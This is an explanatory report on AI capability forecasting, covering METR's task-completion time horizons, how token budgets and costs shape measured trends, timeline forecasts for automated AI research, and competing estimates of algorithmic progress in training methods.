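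METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to finish as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

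P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. H is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if a hypothetical model had H = 4 hours and b = 1, it would succeed on a third of 8-hour tasks and 80% of 1-hour tasks, so its "80% horizon" would be 1 hour.

A 4-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

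The rules for people and agents let both finish their work, but don't equalise what the work costs. In the original experiments, people had up to eight hours per attempt and earned extra for speed or success. Agents have time and token limits, and METR checks afterwards whether the token limit was high enough.

METR uses the success rate over the six runs, not the best run, so the number of attempts does not inflate the horizon. Retrying would also have limited benefit, because a model often gets the same result on every run of a task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

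### The results of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months (about 110 days), and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

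METR needed the harder tasks because its earlier set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she considered that much too low. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, but it was measured on different tasks.

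The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with different treatments of the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but that possibility is untested.

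A constant doubling time also does not mean constant progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task equally harder for a model. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

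Progress on checkable tasks may not extend to tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### When more hours changed the winner

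METR had already shown that whether people or agents perform better can depend on the time limit. Its benchmark RE-Bench (2024) contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a GPU program run faster. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. The experts made better use of extra time. They were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

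By November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. This pilot covers a single task, and the speedup measures human hours, not the money spent on the models.

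Extra time changed the ranking of models less in *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up the software that runs AI models, than it had in RE-Bench. *Infrathon* tested six models on 25 tasks, and their order stayed the same at every point checked from halfway through the time limit onwards. Many runs were close to their final score by halfway, though 33 of the 150 improved by more than 10% in the second half. Extra time helped most on tasks about whole systems, where the typical run needed 41% of its time to reach 90% of its final performance. On tasks about single operations, the best of four short runs did slightly better than one long run.

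### What larger budgets add

AI companies let users choose an *effort setting*, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. An agent's total compute also depends on how many replies it may write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept the effort high, at up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply, and varied the total compute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The lead author works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

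The tests covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. When an agent's history grew too long, the model summarised it and carried on. The agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. The first three columns of figures below come from these tests, averaged over the models. The last column divides the gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

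| Benchmark | Usual upper limit, tokens | New limit, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
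| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond their usual budgets. This fits SWE-Bench Pro better than TerminalBench. The TerminalBench budget limit rose by only 37%, but the gain per doubling of the budget was almost as large as in mathematics, and all six models were still improving when they reached the new limit. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

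Some of these gains require a way to recognise the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when told after each submission whether it was correct, and 8.3 points without this feedback. Even the 8.3-point figure counts a question as solved if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

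*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that beyond a certain point, using extra tokens to extend an agent's run helps no more than using them for independent samples, and often helps less.

### Cost per task against human wages

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the longer horizons come with rising costs. He divides the cost of running an agent by the time the task takes a human, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a person's. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks. The earlier OpenAI model o3 cost $350 an hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon, more than a human would charge.

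One attempt at o3's horizon therefore cost 1.5 × $350 = $525, and half of these attempts failed. If attempts succeed independently with probability p and each costs c, the expected cost of one success is

c / p

which is $1,050 here. Even that is optimistic if, like GPT-5, the model fails some tasks every time.

Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially, but METR's data also support the opposite view. The ratio of the agent's cost to the human's, measured at each model's own time horizon, has not increased across successive frontier models. Growth in the time horizon also barely slows when agents' spending is capped at a small share of the human cost. With a cap of 1/32, the horizon still doubles about every three months.

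These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ord's highest figures come from the far end of each model's curve, where a lot of extra money buys a slightly longer horizon. A cap removes that end, which shortens each model's horizon but need not change how fast horizons grow from one model to the next. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that spending a growing share of human wages has driven most of the trend. It does not show that horizons would grow as quickly on a fixed dollar budget, because the cap in dollars rises with the length of the task.

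### How much of the trend could spending explain?

Suppose the horizon doubles n times a year, spending per task doubles s times a year, and each doubling of spending lengthens the horizon by a fraction r. Spending then explains s × log₂(1 + r) doublings, and the number left at constant spending is

n − s × log₂(1 + r)

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon doubles n = 12 / 3.6 = 3.33 times a year. If spending per task rises fourfold a year (s = 2) and each doubling of spending lengthens the horizon by 20%, both invented figures, then spending accounts for 2 × log₂(1.2) ≈ 0.53 of those doublings. The other 2.81 correspond to a doubling time of 12 / 2.81, or about 4.3 months, at matched spending.

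Ord's figures for GPT-5 give a rough estimate to replace the invented 20%. A 45-minute task at $13 an hour costs about $10, and a 2-hour task at $120 an hour costs $240. The horizon became 2.7 times as long for about 25 times the money, or 24% longer per doubling of spending.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a second measurement, for narrow cybersecurity tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The budget grew 20-fold and the horizon about sevenfold, so the horizon grew by an average of about 57% each time the budget doubled.

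The growth in spending is harder to replace. METR's data suggest that the agent's cost stays a fixed share of the human's. If so, spending on a task at the horizon grows as fast as the horizon, which is tenfold a year. The table combines these figures.

| Growth in spending per year | Longer horizon per doubling of spending | Doublings explained | Matched doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (invented) | 20% (invented) | 0.53 | 4.3 months |
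| 4× (invented) | 24% (GPT-5, software) | 0.61 | 4.4 months |
| 4× (invented) | 57% (AISI, cybersecurity) | 1.30 | 5.9 months |
| 10× (fixed share of human cost) | 24% (GPT-5, software) | 1.02 | 5.2 months |

The cybersecurity row mixes different kinds of tasks and reliability levels, so it is only a rough guide to METR's software trend. Some growth remains in every row after accounting for spending, which explains at most about 40% of the doublings.

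The last row matches budgets by fixing the sum of money spent per task, and its growth rate for the horizon depends on that choice. Ten times as many hours of human work cost an employer ten times as much, so a fixed sum would limit a human's horizon too. For someone deciding whether to hire a person or run an agent, the fair comparison is to let the agent spend the same share of the human cost on every task, and on that basis METR's trend needs hardly any correction.

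### Budgets can bias the trend in either direction

The formula assumes that every model gains equally from extra spending, but newer models tend to gain more, so the trend depends on the budget a tester chooses. The horizons in this example are invented.

| Model | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| New, one year later | 4 hours | 16 hours |

If both models have the small budget, the horizon doubles twice in the year, or every 6 months. If both have the large budget, it doubles every 4 months. Comparing the old model's original small-budget result with the new model's large-budget result exaggerates the trend, giving a doubling time of 3 months. Retesting the old model with the large budget corrects this, but only if the new model also has the large budget. If the new model is kept on the small budget, perhaps because it is expensive to run, the measured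 doubling time rises to 12 months.

AISI's results on its cybersecurity tasks show that the measured rate of progress depends on the token budget, even when every model gets the same budget. At 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models' 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month trend, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

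A low cap on tokens hides progress because longer tasks need more of them. AISI examined 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own, and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

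Newer models can also do more within the same limit. McFadyen and colleagues analysed six benchmarks task by task, and on four of them newer models used fewer tokens on the problems they could solve. The more consistent improvement was that newer models solved problems that earlier models could not.

AISI keeps the low cap because without it the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons, and its longer estimates rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The cap makes models comparable but understates the newest ones. With so few long tasks, the 14-hour estimate and the 57% derived from it are also quite uncertain.

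Testers can publish a curve of success rate against token budget instead of choosing one budget. AISI found that success rates rise by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so testing a handful of budgets may be enough to plot the curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is a lower limit on what the model can do.

### What is possible and what is cheap enough to spread

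A forecast of what AI will be able to do at any price should use the high end of these curves. McFadyen and colleagues write that this end shows what well-funded actors could achieve, and that the low end shows what is accessible to others, including people with few resources who want to misuse a model. A government worried about a single dangerous cyberattack needs a forecast based on the high end, while an economist who wants to know how many firms will replace paid work with agents needs one based on the low end.

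GPT-5 could do some 2-hour tasks, but it made economic sense only for shorter ones. Assume, for illustration, that a human programmer costs $100 an hour. A 45-minute task then costs $75 with the programmer and about $10 per attempt with GPT-5, or $20 per success if each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success. A 2-hour task costs $200 with the programmer and $240 per attempt with GPT-5, or $480 per success at the same success rate. Someone also has to spend time checking each attempt.

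The length of tasks that AI agents can complete at an affordable price can grow even without better models, because token prices fall. A capability that only a large company can pay for this year may be cheap later. A forecast of what agents can do at any price and a forecast of what they can do affordably can therefore give different dates for the same capability.

Factors other than cost also limit wider use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to messier real work, not to spending limits. METR likewise warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that its human completion times apply to people new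 to a project. Matching budgets would not correct for either difference.

### How the AI Futures Project uses this evidence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally relied heavily on time horizons to estimate how much progress would be necessary for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months, depending on the forecaster. This was one reason the forecasts moved earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, for example, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

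Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described "huge weaknesses" in this method in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree about how much the trend will accelerate. They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies.

The November forecast depends mainly on a different METR study. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone, or about 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave such a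 speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations place the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if the speedup is 1.7, and a later date if they also assume it was only 1.2 in May.

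Matching budgets would push back the date in a forecast based on time horizons by months. A time horizon of 27 hours has to double 2.6 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours. That would take 9 to 10 months at METR's measured rate, about 11 months if the doubling time with matched budgets is 4.3 months, and 15 to 16 months if it is 5.9. The slower rates apply only if spending per task stops growing. If companies keep raising it at the same pace, the uncorrected trend is the better forecast of what their agents will do.

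The November forecast would need different data, because its main input is the speed of research. Anthropic's progress could have accelerated because AI helped its staff, or because the company had more computers and researchers. Separating these causes is like separating the contributions of a network and the search around it. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and the same 80% share, the speedup from AI alone could be about 1.2 to 2.4. A smaller share would lower that range further.

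METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is a step towards such data because it held the task and the human hours constant. A larger version could also fix the money spent on each model and include a group without AI. Its results would still not translate directly into overall progress. Lifland and colleagues note that making research as a whole 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, partly because experiments need computing power as well as labour.

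Two of the forecast's other methods could also benefit from matched data. One extrapolates the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and the other relates uplift to models' scores on an index of benchmarks. The index overstates how much the models themselves improved if newer models were run with larger budgets, and understates it if tight limits lowered the newer models' scores.

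Outsiders cannot yet make these corrections for Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the researchers who saw it.

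## Estimates of algorithmic progress when old methods are tuned and scaled properly

Forecasters of AI capabilities need to know how quickly training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Measuring it requires comparing old methods with new ones, so weak baselines can distort estimates of it just as they distort a single results table.

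The *compute-equivalent gain* of an innovation is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. If an old training method needs 6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to reach a certain prediction error and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

Forecasters multiply such gains by the growth in actual compute, which comes from higher spending and cheaper hardware, to estimate the growth in *effective compute*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 3,400-fold in three years. If they become only 1.5 times as efficient each year, it grows about 420-fold in three years.

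### Multiplying the gains that papers claim

Multiplying the gains that papers report for individual innovations is a simple way to estimate total progress, but it also multiplies the errors. If five papers each report a twofold gain, the total is 2⁵ = 32. If each innovation is worth only 1.2 after equal tuning, the total is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Overstating each gain by two thirds therefore makes the total almost 13 times too large. An individual gain can shrink from 2 to 1.2 in practice, as Muon's claimed speedup did when Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW properly.

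Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can mislead even when each gain is correct. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older or alternative version, trying at least three learning rates for each. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it. AdamW gained 1.67 over plain gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word positions gained 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) gained 1.17. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

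Gundlach and colleagues then reverted four components at once to recreate an early transformer. Multiplying the components' separate gains predicted a total gain of 3.55, but the measured total was 1.33. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the prediction was 21.7 and the measurement 7.9. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern network than it did alongside the components of its own time. The size of the discrepancy also depends on the method of measurement, since using individual training curves instead of fitted trends gave totals of 2.7 for the four components and 5.9 for the whole step.

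### Fitting a trend to whole models

The best-known estimate does not multiply anybody's claims. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with their sizes, training data and dates, and their scores on standard texts such as Penn Treebank. They fitted a formula of this form:

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

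L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the year. The exponents α and β describe how much larger models and more text help, while a and b describe how quickly newer methods make better use of parameters and text, respectively. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given error halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The central fit gives a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.9, so the halving time is about 0.72 years.

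Ho and colleagues' main estimate was that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold per year. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but warned that they had not observed a gain that large anywhere in their data.

Fitting a trend to published models avoids the compounding error. Exaggerating an innovation's benefit in a paper does not make the models that use it perform better, so it does not raise the trend. But old models can still be weak baselines if they were poorly tuned. The trend would then count an improvement from tuning alone, like the one Melis and colleagues achieved with the LSTM, as algorithmic progress. For a forecaster, counting it is partly right because better tuning does save compute, but developers can correct a bad setting only once.

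A more serious problem is that newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that companies choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If companies with better methods tend to use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, the fit could overestimate progress ninefold. Whitfill calls this calculation a first pass because the two values could differ for other reasons, and the bias could also go in the opposite direction. In his simulations with a moderate correlation between data and the quality of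 methods, estimates of progress ranged from 16.5% to 93% a year when the true rate was 45%.

Estimates also depend on the target accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates a halving time for image classifiers of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy but less than one month at 88%.

### Gains that grow with the training budget

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gain from most innovations they tested stayed the same as training runs got larger. The change from LSTMs to transformers was an exception.

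To avoid using a weak LSTM, they started from Melis and colleagues' recipe, dropped a feature that hurt performance on their data, and checked that one layer worked better than two. For each type of network, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes. They then measured how far the prediction error exceeded 1.9, the estimated minimum for any model on this text. This excess error fell with compute C as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM.

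Halving the excess error therefore takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much compute for the transformer, and 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much for the LSTM. Each halving makes the transformer's compute-equivalent gain about 18 times larger. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 at an excess error of 3.4 and 29 at 2.5. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports only one doesn't show forecasters how the gain grows as the error falls.

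To estimate total progress from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The second row shows the move to the "Chinchilla" ratio of text to parameters, whose benefit also depends on scale. The third includes a twofold gain, taken from other studies, for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their weights for each token. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

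Gundlach and colleagues estimate 3,360-fold progress over eleven years, while Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 covers nine. Gundlach and colleagues compare the two totals directly and find a gap of 6.5-fold. Over eleven years, Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months gives about 54,000, so the gap is closer to 16-fold. The annual rates are still fairly similar, at 2.1-fold for Gundlach and colleagues and 2.7-fold for Ho and colleagues.

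The extrapolation is bold, since the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The LSTM may also still be undertuned for large budgets. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effort might improve the LSTM's curve.

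When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Ever larger mixture-of-experts models appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so that comparison shows no annual progress.

### Newer estimates disagree

Recent studies of whole models mostly find faster progress than Ho and colleagues did in 2024. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. To estimate how much the score improves from extra compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold a year, but results differed so much between the three generations that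 the range runs from 1-fold to 50-fold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and separated the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress was 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) follows only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, which gives the much higher rate in its title.

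Some of these savings may come from not counting all the compute used. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 study, gives the example of DistilBERT. This small model kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute because it learned from the larger model's outputs. The apparent gain is about 33-fold, but only if the larger model's compute is left out. Some studies try to exclude models trained this way.

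Two newer experiments avoid this problem by retraining models under fixed conditions. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and tuned the learning rates for most of the recipes. At 10¹⁹ operations, better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain and better text a 12.0-fold gain. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, and multiplying them gives 44. However, the combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

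Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Everyone uses the same training text, so only the training method can improve. Compared with GPT-2's 2019 methods, the gain was a factor of about 1.6 a year, or about 2.2 with a rough allowance for better text. Some of the winning techniques may work only at this model size.

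| Source | Basis | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | trend across 231 models | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | capability scores | 6 |
| Mertens and colleagues | shared progress across 809 models | 3.5 |
| MIRI | most efficient models | 60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | retraining at 10¹⁹ operations | 1.6 |
| Gundlach | training contest, fixed text | 1.6 |

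The lower rates from the experiments do not rule out the higher ones, because the experiments are small and miss gains that appear only at large scale. They also leave out reinforcement learning and other post-training, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest score on a knowledge test fell 50-fold in about two years. The gains found in small-scale experiments on training recipes do not explain such a fast fall, though training data chosen to suit the test might.

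In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that scale-dependent gains could explain much of the measured progress. He objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude and did not test better data themselves. He adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this improvement more easily. His best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

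Another reply, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. It cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute instead of staying at a constant factor of 2. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰.

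### Which forecasts would change

Matched reporting would matter most for forecasts in which compute stops growing at its usual pace. Suppose, hypothetically, that methods improve threefold a year while compute grows fivefold. In one case, the whole improvement is independent of scale. In the other, a factor of 1.5 is independent of scale, and the remaining factor of 2 appears only because compute grew fivefold.

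| Annual growth in compute | Effective compute, gains independent of scale | Effective compute, gains partly dependent on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 15× | 15× |
| 2× | 6× | 4× |
| none | 3× | 1.5× |

The two versions agree as long as compute keeps growing fivefold, so a forecast that continues the past trend needs little correction. Matched reporting also would not change the measured growth in compute or trends in capability such as time horizons, which do not depend on how much of the improvement came from better methods. The cost of running a finished model is a separate input, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements cut it about threefold a year.

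Forecasts of a *software intelligence explosion* would change more. In this scenario, AI systems improve their own training methods so quickly that progress accelerates even without more computers. Forecasters estimate its likelihood partly from how much efficiency past research effort produced. Ho notes that some of them used his 2024 rate of about 3× a year, and that his current guess of 10× would make an explosion look more likely. But if much of the past gain came from larger training runs, researchers deserve less credit for it, and an explosion looks less likely. On balance, he now thinks it less likely than he did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the same problem with the usual formula, in which capability is the product of algorithmic quality and training compute. If new algorithms work well only at large scale, automating research would not bring their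 full benefit until developers had enough compute to use them.

Forecasters still use the older figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools the 8.4-month halving time with other estimates to set its baseline rate.

The rate of algorithmic progress also affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, and warns that this progress could eventually make such limits unworkable. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the legal limit is 10²⁴. Methods would have to become 100 times as efficient before a developer could train it within the limit. That would take about 13 months at a factor of 60 a year, just over four years at 3, and almost ten years at 1.6. Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains make a fixed limit more effective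 than earlier estimates implied, and weaken the case for also restricting research. But the slowest rate comes from experiments far below 10²⁴ operations, so a government could not safely rely on having ten years.
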